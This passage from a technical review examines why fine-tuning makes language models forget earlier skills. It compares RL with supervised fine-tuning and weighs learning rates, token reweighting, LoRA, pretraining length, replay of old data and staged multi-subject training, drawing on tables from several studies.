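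In Miahi and Belilovsky's runs, about 99% of weights received a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also attributes this sparsity to the conversion to bfloat16, in a 30-billion-parameter model under five RL settings. Updates stayed almost as sparse when Miahi and Belilovsky used answers from versions of the model up to 31 steps old, so the sparsity doesn't depend on sampling from the current model.

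Rounding alone doesn't explain why so many weights look unchanged after a whole run, because training software usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which small updates accumulate. After more than 8,000 steps, 86% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights were still unchanged. At the learning rate above, 8,000 steps in one direction would add up to 0.024, enough to change most weights visibly. Successive updates must therefore largely cancel out or be much smaller than the learning rate.

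Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Path Not Taken* that the visible changes also follow a pattern. Using a stricter test for unchanged weights, they found that RL left 36–92% of weights unchanged, while SFT left 0.6–18.8% unchanged. Raising the RL learning rate removed most of this sparsity. But across five RL runs from the same model, with different data and algorithms, the changed weights in one layer overlapped more than expected by chance (about 0.58 against 0.43, where 1 means identical sets).

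They conclude that the original model steers RL away from its principal weights, those that contribute most to a layer's strongest directions. When they restricted RL to the principal weights, performance dropped markedly, but training only small weights outside that group gave about the same results as ordinary RL. Rounding could explain part of the pattern, because a small weight needs a smaller update to change visibly. However, RL also rotated the layers' strongest directions less than SFT did, a measure that doesn't depend on counting changed weights.

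The number of changed weights is therefore a poor explanation for why RL does less damage. In the expansion above, damage depends on the update's direction and how sensitive the old task is to it, so changing a few sensitive weights can do more harm than slightly changing all of them. The sparsity mostly reflects RL's very small steps, whereas SFT often takes much larger ones.

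## How much depends on step size, training length and the starting model?

Much of the damage blamed on imitation comes from training with too high a learning rate. In several experiments, a lower rate kept most of the gain on the target task and removed most of the loss on other tasks, and in two comparisons it brought SFT roughly level with RL. A lower rate doesn't close the gap in every case. Some starting models also lose more than others under the same training.

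### A fivefold change in the learning rate

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, trained three small models by SFT (this is a different group from the one that averaged weights after RLHF). One task was MedCalc, with about 10,000 medical calculations and their worked solutions. The other was ESCI, with 49,000 shopping searches, where the model decides whether a product is an exact match, a substitute, a complement or irrelevant. The general score is the average of IFEval, GSM8K and HumanEval. For each run, they kept the checkpoint with the best target score, as a developer interested only in the new task would do. These are the results on MedCalc:

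| Model | Target, rate 0.000001 | General | Target, rate 0.000005 | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 | 62.0 | 54.6 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 | 78.4 | 57.8 | 54.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.9 | 67.3 | 55.1 | 26.6 |

On average, the higher learning rate added 2.4 points on the target task and lowered scores elsewhere by 31 points. The lower rate also did some damage. Averaging the tuned Gemma model's weights with the original ones raised its general score from 67.3 to 76.4, so training had probably lowered that score by at least nine points.

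On ESCI, the higher learning rate was acceptable when the training answers contained only the label, but the lower rate was clearly better when they included written reasoning before the label.

Lin and colleagues explain both findings with a bound on how much worse the model gets at predicting general text:

$$\Delta L_{\text{general}} \le k_1\Delta + k_2\Delta^2 s$$

Here $\Delta$ is the improvement on the target text, and $s$, between 0 and 1, measures how far a single update moves the model's output probabilities. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and the data. The bound assumes that the model already predicts the general text well. For runs with the same improvement on the target text, smaller steps lower this upper limit on the damage. But the limit never reaches zero, because the first term doesn't depend on step size. It can also fall without the damage falling. A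 model that predicts general text less well also doesn't necessarily give fewer correct answers.

A second result is that the largest safe step is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of improbable tokens in a training example. Quadrupling $n$ halves the safe step. A bare label contains few improbable tokens, which fits the result on ESCI.

### The comparison with RL, run again

Chen and colleagues seem to contradict this, because their SFT runs at a low rate never reached the target score of the runs at a high one. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, went back to the same training data and tests with two of the same Llama models. They first reproduced the heavy losses from SFT. They then cut the learning rate to a fifth or a tenth and the batch size (the number of examples per update) from 128 to 16 or 32. Each cell gives the target gain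 and then the off-target loss:

| Model and task | SFT, high rate | SFT, low rate | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 9.3 / 33.0 | 12.1 / −0.6 | 12.0 / 1.2 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 22.6 / 25.9 | 18.2 / 1.6 | 21.4 / 2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 4.3 / 24.0 | 6.2 / 2.7 | 8.7 / 0.1 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 26.3 / 20.8 | 24.6 / 3.9 | 21.6 / 0.3 |

The gap between SFT and RL disappears for the larger model on MMLU, where Chen and colleagues had seen SFT do the most damage. For the smaller model, RL still does less damage. Joshi and colleagues tried several settings for SFT and only one for GRPO, so the comparison may now favour SFT slightly. They left out Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, because its released demonstrations contain no reasoning. Training on bare answers may explain some of the large losses that Chen and colleagues found there.

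Two differences could reconcile the results. Chen and colleagues tested the low rate on the model's own answers, to which it already assigns fairly high probability and which therefore produce weaker updates than a larger model's answers. Their low-rate runs may also have stopped before the model had learned the task. They compared rates of 0.00001 and 0.0001, for two or ten epochs. With about 10,000 examples, their ten epochs in batches of 128 make some 800 updates, while two epochs in batches of 16, as in Joshi and colleagues' runs with the 1-billion-parameter model, make 1,250. The Adam optimiser changes a weight by at most roughly the learning rate in each update, so a weight could move about 0.008 in the ten-epoch run at the low rate and 0.025 in Joshi and colleagues' runs.

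By the same count, a weight could move only 0.016 in the damaging high-rate run, less than in the harmless run, so total distance is a poor explanation for the damage. In further experiments, Joshi and colleagues measured the size of the weight changes in three ways and saw no noticeable difference between runs that caused severe forgetting and runs that did not. The expansion of a single training step implied that smaller steps help only if they lead to different weights, and here they apparently did.

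### Self-distillation against well-tuned imitation

Joshi and colleagues also retested SDFT, the self-distillation method that had done far less damage than SFT. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with seven learning rates and three batch sizes, and chose the run with the highest sum of new-task and old-task accuracy. On chemistry, SFT gained 34.6 points on the new task and lost 1.4 on old tasks, while SDFT gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. On tool use, both methods gained 28.5 points and lost between two and three. Choosing the SFT run by its chemistry score alone, as is usual, increased the gain by 2.2 points and the loss by 7.1.

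SDFT kept its lead on the third task, legal questions from the American bar exam. It gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4, while SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. With the loss capped at three points, SDFT could gain 18.5 points and SFT only 7.3. Training on the model's own text therefore seems to help when a task can't be learned at a low learning rate. SDFT also tolerated a wider range of rates, though it too did severe damage at the highest ones.

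At the highest learning rate, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests where the model writes its own answer and by 3 to 8 points on tests where it chooses from fixed options. This matches the earlier evidence that fine-tuning damages how a model answers more easily than what it knows.

A third epoch at a low learning rate helped a little on chemistry but didn't match the best two-epoch runs, so training longer did not fully substitute for a higher rate. Stopping earlier would not have prevented the severe losses, because they began early in training.

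A low learning rate can even look worse if the run is short. When Ren and colleagues trained on long reasoning, the smaller rate left IFEval scores lower after one epoch, probably because the model was still in its temporary dip. Shenfeld and colleagues searched over learning rates when they compared SFT with RL and still found a gap. The learning rate explains a large part of the reported difference, but the evidence doesn't suggest that it explains all of it.

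### Why improbable tokens dominate an update

A language model gives each possible next token $j$ a score $z_j$ and turns the scores into probabilities $p_j$. If the training text has token $y$ at this position, the gradient of the SFT loss is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_j} = p_j - \mathbb{1}[j = y]$$

where the last term is 1 for the training token and 0 for all others. Training raises the score of $y$ in proportion to $1 - p_y$ and lowers each other score in proportion to its probability.

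Suppose the model gives the training token a probability of 0.95 and one other token 0.05. The gradient with respect to the logits then has a length of 0.07. If the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.99 instead, the length is 1.40, about twenty times as long. The effect on the weights also depends on the layers below, but a few improbable tokens can outweigh many probable ones. Adam rescales the total, so these tokens mainly influence the direction of the update rather than its length.

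Most tokens in MedCalc's training answers were already easy for the models to predict. The hard ones tended to be medical facts, such as a conversion factor between drugs, or wordings that the models would not have chosen. Reducing the influence of hard tokens may protect old skills, but it also risks weakening the ones that teach the task.

*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) changes the step size rather than the tokens. It derives a bound in which the forgetting from one update is at most proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the batch's loss. Its method, FINCH, therefore sets the learning rate in inverse proportion to that square root. If the loss falls from 4 to 1 during training, the rate doubles. The rate is lowest at the start, when the loss is highest. This is also when severe forgetting began in Joshi and colleagues' runs.

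### Two ways to weaken them

Token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR), which Lin and colleagues propose, multiplies the loss on each token by

$$w = p_y^{1/\tau}$$

and treats this weight as a constant when computing the gradient. With $\tau = 1$, a token with a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of 0.01. Its pull on its own score falls from 0.99 to about 0.01, below that of a token with a probability of 0.95 (about 0.05). The setting $\tau$ follows the median loss in each batch, and a minimum weight keeps hard tokens from vanishing altogether. As the model learns, some of those tokens become more probable and count for more.

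On MedCalc, at the higher learning rate, TALR raised the average general score from 38.1 with ordinary SFT to 50.2 and lowered the target score from 55.8 to 54.2. Ordinary SFT at the lower rate scored 69.2 on general skills and 53.4 on the target. A developer would therefore prefer TALR at the higher rate only if 0.8 points of target accuracy mattered more than 19 points of general skill. At the lower rate, TALR raised the general score by 2.5 points and lowered the target score by 3.3.

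TALR can't tell a token that the model doesn't know from one that it disagrees with. In both cases the probability may be 0.01, but in the first the model spreads the rest over a hundred possibilities, and in the second it puts 0.99 on a single rival. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* calls the second case a confident conflict. Its method, EAFT, weights each token by the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of uncertainty:

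$$w = \frac{H_{20}}{\ln 20}$$

where $H_{20}$ is the entropy over the 20 most probable tokens. In the example, the confident conflict gets a weight of about 0.02 and the uncertain token a much higher one.

The paper argues that confident conflicts do harm because they cause especially large gradients. That can be only part of the reason, since the gradient above differs by at most about 40% between the two cases when the training token has the same probability in both. The more plausible cause is that training has to undo what the model already knows.

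The main test used 19,000 mathematics solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Each cell gives the average mathematics score and then the average of MMLU, IFEval and a Chinese test of what pronouns refer to:

| Model | Original | SFT | TALR | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.3 / 81.1 | 69.4 / 76.5 | 64.4 / 76.2 | 69.3 / 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 43.8 / 84.8 | 66.5 / 81.6 | 59.5 / 79.9 | 65.5 / 83.7 |
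| GLM-4 9B | 34.5 / 76.6 | 40.1 / 70.6 | 40.0 / 71.5 | 39.4 / 72.7 |

EAFT kept nearly all of the gain from SFT and reduced the damage in all three models. The 32-billion-parameter model provides the best evidence, because the smallest one hardly improved at mathematics under any method. TALR did slightly more damage than SFT in both Qwen models and produced smaller gains, so its success on MedCalc may not carry over to other data. The table shows only one SFT setting per model. Given Joshi and colleagues' results, it should also include SFT at a lower learning rate.

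EAFT also reduced the damage from 4.8 to 1.6 points in medicine and from 6.3 to 3.6 in tool use, though neither method raised the target score by more than about a point. Dropping tokens worked worse than weighting them. When the researchers ignored the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, the mathematics score fell to 65.6, below the untrained model's score. Confident conflicts evidently contain some of what the model has to learn. EAFT is unsuitable for correcting a model's firm but mistaken beliefs, since it would protect them.

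### Does LoRA forget less, or only learn less?

LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, is known for the trade-off named in the title of a 2024 paper by Dan Biderman and colleagues, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. If LoRA does both, it may protect old skills only because it learns less, as happens when training is stopped early. In CapTrack's trial, settings that taught the model more law also did more damage, which fits this explanation.

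Lin and colleagues' results on MedCalc are even less favourable to LoRA. In all three models, LoRA learned far less than ordinary SFT at the lower learning rate and also had lower general scores. Qwen2.5-3B scored 12.6% on MedCalc after LoRA training at that rate, about the same as Wang and colleagues reported for the untrained model. But LoRA normally needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, so these runs mostly show how it performs when both use the same rate. The Gemma model's general score was 12.4 at both rates, which looks more like a failed run than gradual forgetting.

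LoRA doesn't reliably prevent damage when the learning rate is high enough to learn the task. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* reports that LoRA learned the new task but caused substantial forgetting. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026), a mathematics model trained on programming with LoRA at a rate of 0.00005 gained 5.4 points on a programming test, but its MATH-500 score fell from 73.0 to 42.3. Sabbaghi and colleagues had turned to LoRA because full fine-tuning also caused a large drop. There is still no comparison in which both methods use well-chosen rates and reach the same gain on the target task. Joshi and colleagues list low-rank tuning among their open questions.

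### Models that had more pretraining

The same fine-tuning can do more damage to a model that has had more pretraining. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They trained each checkpoint on Anthropic's conversation data, using the learning rate that gave the best result on the target. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining was better than the one with 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it was up to 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint at following instructions and about 2% worse on school science questions, roughly level with a checkpoint pretrained on half as much text.

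These checkpoints came from a single pretraining run in which the learning rate was falling, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of text. Springer and colleagues therefore pretrained their own small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and let the learning rate fall to zero in each. Adding the same amount of random noise to the weights harmed the prediction of ordinary web text more in models with longer pretraining, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate.

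Longer pretraining thus improves a model but also makes it more sensitive to change. The improvement outweighs the added sensitivity when changes are small, but when they are large the sensitivity eventually dominates, and this happens sooner at higher learning rates. Noise has no objective and no training answers, so neither can explain the damage in the noise experiment.

The effect didn't appear in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. If it depends on the number of tokens per parameter, a model of that size would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach the point at which the effect began in OLMo-1B. Some current models may have passed that point, but the study didn't test any.

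### Preparing a model for later fine-tuning

Developers can also try to make a skill robust before anyone fine-tunes the model again. Sabbaghi and colleagues' method, FRPO, is a variant of GRPO that looks for a model whose reward stays high even after its answers shift. It considers every model $Q$ within a certain average KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, of the one in training, and maximises the reward of the worst. This works out to maximising

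$$-\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\right]$$

along with the usual KL penalty. When $\lambda$ is large, this is close to the average reward, as in GRPO. When it is small, bad answers weigh heavily. Suppose one model always earns 0.8, and another earns 1 nine times out of ten and otherwise 0. The second has the better average, 0.9. At $\lambda = 2$ it still scores higher, with 0.87, but at $\lambda = 0.2$ it scores only 0.45. The reasoning is that later training could easily make its occasional failures more common.

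In the experiment with mathematics and programming, the MATH-500 score of the model trained with GRPO fell from 73.0 to 42.3. With FRPO at $\lambda = 2$, it fell only to 64.5, and the final programming score was almost the same as with GRPO. FRPO did better than GRPO on MATH-500 at all seven values of $\lambda$ tested, but the size of the benefit depended on $\lambda$, with scores ranging from 44.5 to 64.5.

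Sabbaghi and colleagues also trained two Mistral models to refuse harmful requests, one with FRPO and one with GRPO, and then fine-tuned both on school mathematics. Afterwards, the FRPO model refused more harmful requests and had learned slightly more mathematics (56.2% against 55.5%). Both models had the same later training with the same objective, so the difference came from the starting point. But FRPO can protect only what its reward measures. After the mathematics training, both models scored 24.4 on HumanEval, down from 31.1 for the FRPO model and 32.3 for the GRPO model.

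## How much does the mix of training data matter?

Replay, which means mixing old material into the new training data, prevented much of the damage in most experiments, and sometimes 1% old material was enough. The answers in the new data also matter. When researchers trained one model on different sets of answers to the same mathematics questions, one set made it much better at programming and another made it much worse.

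### A model with two behaviours

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, treat a model as a mixture of an old behaviour and a new one:

$$q_s(y) = s\,p_{\text{old}}(y) + (1-s)\,p_{\text{new}}(y)$$

In the simplest case, training can change only $s$, the share of the old behaviour. SFT on new data alone minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,q_s)$. If the two behaviours never produce the same answer, the model gives every new answer $1-s$ times its correct probability, so

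$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,q_s) = -\ln(1-s)$$

This is 0.69 nats when the old share is one half, and it reaches zero only when the old share is zero. The model that best fits the new data therefore no longer produces the old behaviour at all, although it could still represent that behaviour perfectly. The same is true when the behaviours overlap, unless they are identical.

Now suppose that a fraction $\lambda$ of the training data is old. The divergence between data and model becomes

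$$\lambda \ln\frac{\lambda}{s} + (1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{1-s}$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to the old share $s$ is $(1-\lambda)/(1-s) - \lambda/s$, which is zero only at $s = \lambda$. If 5% of the training data is old, the loss is lowest when the old share is 5%, whether that share started at 10% or at 90%.

Real training usually stops well before the optimum. If a logistic parameter controls $s$, as in the paper, gradient descent on new data alone gives $ds/dt = -s^2(1-s)$. The old share falls from 50% to 10% in about 10 units of time, and then takes another 92 units to reach 1%. A short run may leave a good part of the old behaviour in place.

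### The contrast with RL

For RL, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan reverse the order of the KL divergence and minimise $\mathrm{KL}(q_s\,\|\,p^*)$, where the target $p^*$ already gives the old behaviour a share $\alpha$. The minimum is at $s = \alpha$, so the old behaviour survives. SFT on samples from $p^*$ would also end at $s = \alpha$, so the contrast between SFT and RL comes from their different targets, not from the order of the divergence.

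The share of old behaviour in the target depends on the reward and the KL penalty. Suppose the original model shows the old behaviour 90% of the time, and the new behaviour earns a reward of 1 while the old earns 0. The formula for RL's ideal model then gives a target with 77% old behaviour if the penalty coefficient is 1, but only 0.04% if it is 0.1. The paper similarly concludes that TTT-Discover, a method related to RL, can lose the old behaviour if its KL penalty is too weak. In several experiments, however, RL did little damage without any KL penalty, and the two-behaviour model doesn't explain why.

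A second result is that if each behaviour is a bell curve and the old curve is already correct, RL disturbs the old curve only to the extent that the two overlap. With equal shares, the probability of attributing an old answer to the new curve is at most $\frac{1}{2}e^{-\delta^2/8}$, where $\delta$ is the distance between the curves in standard deviations. This limit is 30% at a distance of 2 and 0.6% at a distance of 6. However, the two curves have separate parameters, while the skills of a real network share weights, so the model leaves out most of what researchers mean by interference. Like the simulation by Chen and colleagues that it builds on, it also has no prompts.

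Replay serves a different purpose in RL, where it only makes training more reliable. If the old behaviour has fallen to 1% of the model's answers, a batch of 64 sampled answers has a 53% chance of containing none of it, leaving the update no examples of it to use. Drawing 5% of the samples from the old behaviour reduces this chance to 2%. Reweighting the samples keeps the average update unchanged.

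### How much old data is enough?

The best evidence for very small amounts comes from Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. They fine-tuned pretrained models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text, including emails, court opinions and scientific papers. They measured forgetting as the rise in the model's loss on pretraining text, and fitted it with

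$$\Delta L = A\,\frac{D^{b}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{a}} + E$$

where $D$ is the number of new tokens, $N$ the number of parameters and $p$ the fraction of old data. The other letters are constants for each kind of text. In this formula, replay has the same effect as making the model $1+Bp$ times larger. For scientific papers, $B$ is 544 and $a$ is 0.74, so 1% of old data acts like a 6.4-fold increase in size and removes 75% of the first term. It removes 96% for generated mathematics problems and about half for Wikipedia articles, which resemble the pretraining text more closely. The loss on the new text barely changed.

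This is consistent with the two-behaviour model, even though 1% of old data preserves an old share of only 1% in that model. A fall in share from 100% to 1% adds just $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, to the loss on a whole old document, which is 0.0045 nats per token over a 1,024-token training sequence. Once the opening words have shown what kind of text it is, the model can predict the rest as well as before. By this reasoning, the share matters most when a prompt leaves open which behaviour to use, such as whether to give a short answer or a long derivation. That would fit the evidence that answer format is more fragile than knowledge.

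Instruction-tuned models needed much more replay in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*. The researchers trained four Qwen2.5 models with LoRA on five small writing tasks, such as simplifying a text or writing a headline. They added web text similar to what the models had probably seen in pretraining, and averaged the off-target loss over six benchmarks:

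| Old texts per new example | Off-target loss | With a weak KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 4.9 | 2.0 |

Adding one old text per fine-tuning example removed about two thirds of the damage, and increasing the number from three to seven removed no more. The gain on the new tasks stayed at about 2.5 points throughout. Some damage may have remained because web text contains few examples of a model obeying instructions, and two of the six benchmarks test instruction following and programming.

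Without replay, the largest of these four models lost 20.9 points and the smallest lost 9.3, whereas forgetting decreased with model size in Bethune and colleagues' experiments. The four models were all trained with a learning rate that was chosen on the 3-billion-parameter model and may have been too high for the larger ones.

### Real text or the model's own?

Most developers don't publish their pretraining data, but a language model can generate a substitute. This self-generated replay is meant only to preserve old skills, unlike self-distillation. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with 205 million parameters on educational web pages and fine-tuned it on mathematical text. Replaying the model's own samples prevented forgetting as well as replaying the real pretraining data did.

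One use of the replay text was to train the model to predict it, and the other was to penalise $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ on it. For self-generated text, both give the same update on average, but the KL penalty is less noisy because it uses all the original model's probabilities at each token. The KL penalty also prevented slightly more forgetting.

The choice mattered more when they taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing circuits. To get replay text, they gave the original model only the marker that opens a document, and it produced articles, stories and programs. They also tried text from the pretraining data of another model, OLMo 3. The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting with either source. Training the model to predict the OLMo text caused more forgetting than using no replay, perhaps because the model had to learn the unfamiliar text as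 well.

*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay* contradicts both findings. Its researchers couldn't get the model to generate text varied enough to help, but training on substitute web text helped a good deal. Differences in prompting might explain the first disagreement. The second is harder to explain, although the Qwen models lost far more without replay, so there was more damage for even imperfect old data to prevent. Marek and colleagues also tested the Llama model only on knowledge and science questions, so their success is weak evidence about instruction following.

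### When replay stops helping

Replay can't prevent forgetting when a model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model stores 2 to 4 bits per parameter, or 1.5 to 3 megabytes for a model with 6 million parameters. They pretrained a model of that size mostly on English and then fine-tuned it on Spanish. After pretraining on 20 tokens per parameter, it learned Spanish without getting worse at English. After 17,000 tokens per parameter, every improvement in Spanish made its English worse, even with replay. This supports the finding by Springer and colleagues that longer pretraining can make a model more fragile. Some small released models were trained on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, so the limit may matter in practice, but nobody has shown this for a model of useful size.

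When the model has enough capacity, replay can also help it learn the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. Adding ordinary web text lowered the loss on the new data in all three cases. Without replay, the models would have needed up to 1.87 times as much new data to do as well. Replaying general instructions also raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B at navigating websites by up to 4.5%. The benefit disappeared when three quarters of the new data had already appeared in pretraining, and in that case too much replay sometimes did harm.

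The right ratio of general data to new data depends on the task, and finding it takes a lot of compute. *Finetune Once* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a good ratio for one field rarely suits another. Testing one, three and five parts of general data to each part of new data takes three training runs, which together process 12 times the amount of new data.

### Recipes for several skills

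Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) published an early study of mixing skills by SFT, *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning*. They trained LLaMA models on school mathematics, code and general conversations, either mixed together or in stages. These are the scores for the 33-billion-parameter model. MT-Bench tests conversation, and GPT-4 marks the answers out of ten.

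| Training data | GSM8K | HumanEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 57.9 | 15.5 | 3.2 |
| Code only | 6.1 | 26.8 | 4.2 |
| Conversations only | 26.1 | 24.3 | 6.6 |
| All three mixed | 56.7 | 18.9 | 6.1 |
| Mathematics and code, then conversations | 44.2 | 24.4 | 6.4 |
| The same, with 1/256 of the old data in stage two | 56.4 | 25.0 | 6.7 |

Training on conversations last lowered mathematics scores by 12 points compared with mixing all the data, and replaying 1/256 of the mathematics and code data recovered nearly all of that loss. In the smallest model, the same amount of replay recovered only about 60% of the loss. The differences in code scores are mostly too small to interpret.

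Mixing all the data was worse for conversation, however. Replaying more than a quarter of the specialised data in the second stage also lowered the conversation score. Dong and colleagues suspect that data sets conflict most when they are similar but not the same. The conflict weakened when the researchers removed code and mathematics from the conversations.

*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes Jupiter-N, a version of Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super with added training in Welsh, British customs and the use of a computer terminal. About 22% of the training examples were replay, a mix of the original model's answers and data from its earlier training. Accuracy rose from 43.6% to 52.7% on terminal tasks and from 56.0% to 61.3% on a Welsh knowledge test. Scores on GSM8K (maths) and IFEval (instruction following) stayed level or rose slightly.

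It is unclear how much of this success is due to replay. The training used LoRA at a low learning rate, which may have been enough to preserve the model's other skills, and Drayson reports no results for the large model trained without replay. In trials with a 4-billion-parameter model, the IFEval score fell from 88.7 to 86.1 without replay and only to 88.2 with self-generated replay, while the GSM8K score fell by more than four points either way. Other settings also changed between those trials, so they are not a controlled comparison.

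The replay data in these recipes resembled the data the at-risk skills were learned from, as did the pretraining text that protected InstructGPT's reading scores. General data without that resemblance may protect those skills less, which could be why replacing CapTrack's legal mixture with general examples gave no consistent protection.

### The same questions with different answers

Ren and colleagues compared four training sets of about 20,000 examples each. Three contained the same mathematics questions. The first had long reasoning by Qwen3-32B, checked for correct final answers, and the second had the same solutions without the reasoning. The third had solutions written by people, from a collection called NuminaMath, which were usually short and sometimes skipped steps. The fourth set had long reasoning about Countdown, the number puzzle. These are the results for Qwen3-14B-Base:

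| Training data | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Long reasoning | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Same solutions, no reasoning | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| NuminaMath | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown reasoning | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

The subject of the questions can't explain these differences. Training on long reasoning raised the programming score by 17.6 points, while training on NuminaMath lowered it by 17.1. Even training on reasoning about a number puzzle improved programming and science scores. NuminaMath also lowered the programming and IFEval scores of two other models, so the result isn't unique to this model.

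Ren and colleagues attribute the damage to the quality of the solutions, but the solutions also differed in who wrote them. A larger model from the same family wrote the better ones, and its wording was probably more familiar to the model being trained than human wording. Long reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 worked about as well as Qwen's, which suggests that the solutions need not come from the same model family, though R1's text is still written by a model. Having Qwen3-32B rewrite the NuminaMath solutions without correcting their gaps would separate the effects of quality and familiarity. Training on all four sets also used the same fairly high learning rate, and a lower one might have reduced the damage from NuminaMath.

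The subject of the training data still has some influence. In another run, training on long reasoning about code raised the LiveCodeBench score to 66.9, compared with 55.1 for training on mathematics, but gave a lower score in competition mathematics (60.3 against 66.0). The starting model matters too. Training on Countdown reasoning barely improved InternLM2.5-20B's mathematics and lowered its IFEval score from 51.1 to 39.6.

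### RL on several subjects, together or in sequence

Developers who use RL for several subjects also have to decide whether to train on them together or one after another. The choice matters only if the subjects conflict. Suppose one subject has the loss $(w-1)^2$ and another has the loss $(w+1)^2$, where $w$ is a weight they share. Training on both together ends at $w=0$, where both losses are 1. Training on the first and then the second ends at $w=-1$, where the losses are 4 and 0. If the subjects depended on different weights, both methods would work equally well.

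Training in stages is common. According to *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 both went through RL for reasoning, then other training, then RL for general use. Nvidia divided training further in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), with separate stages for human preferences, instruction following, mathematics, code and software engineering, in that order. The preference stage came first because it made answers less wordy and repetitive, which left more room for reasoning within the length limit.

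The best order of training stages can differ between models. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a conflict between following instructions strictly and giving the answers that people prefer, and the model's designers looked for an order that would limit such conflicts. They also trained on subjects together when these didn't conflict. They used a further step to recover scores that had fallen in earlier stages, so the sequence did cause some losses even with RL.

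*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the report on the model behind Jupiter-N, takes the opposite approach for most subjects. The main RL stage mixed all the automatically checked tasks so that every update reflected all of them, which the developers say helps keep performance on individual tasks from dropping. Software engineering had its own stage because its long attempts would have held up the rest of the training. Training on human preferences came last, whereas the first Nemotron-Cascade started with it.

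Others keep the stages and try to protect earlier skills. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) trained CompassMax-V3-Thinking first on code, mathematics and instructions, then added shopping, tool use and general questions while replaying the medium and hard problems from the first stage. Leaving out the easy problems suits RL, because GRPO learns nothing from a problem that the model always solves. *CARE-RL* (2026) changes the updates instead. After each stage, it finds the main directions in which each layer's weights have moved. It then splits every later update into parts that follow, oppose or are independent of those directions, and treats each part differently. Unlike the measure in *Geometry Conflict*, this method can distinguish an update from its exact reverse.

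These reports give reasons for each design, but the models differ in too many ways for their scores to show which arrangement is better. Successive RL stages caused forgetting in Luo and colleagues' runs but no overall loss in *Denser ≠ Better*. A fair test would train copies of one model on the same prompts with the same amount of computation, one copy with the prompts mixed together and the others in stages, each in a different order.
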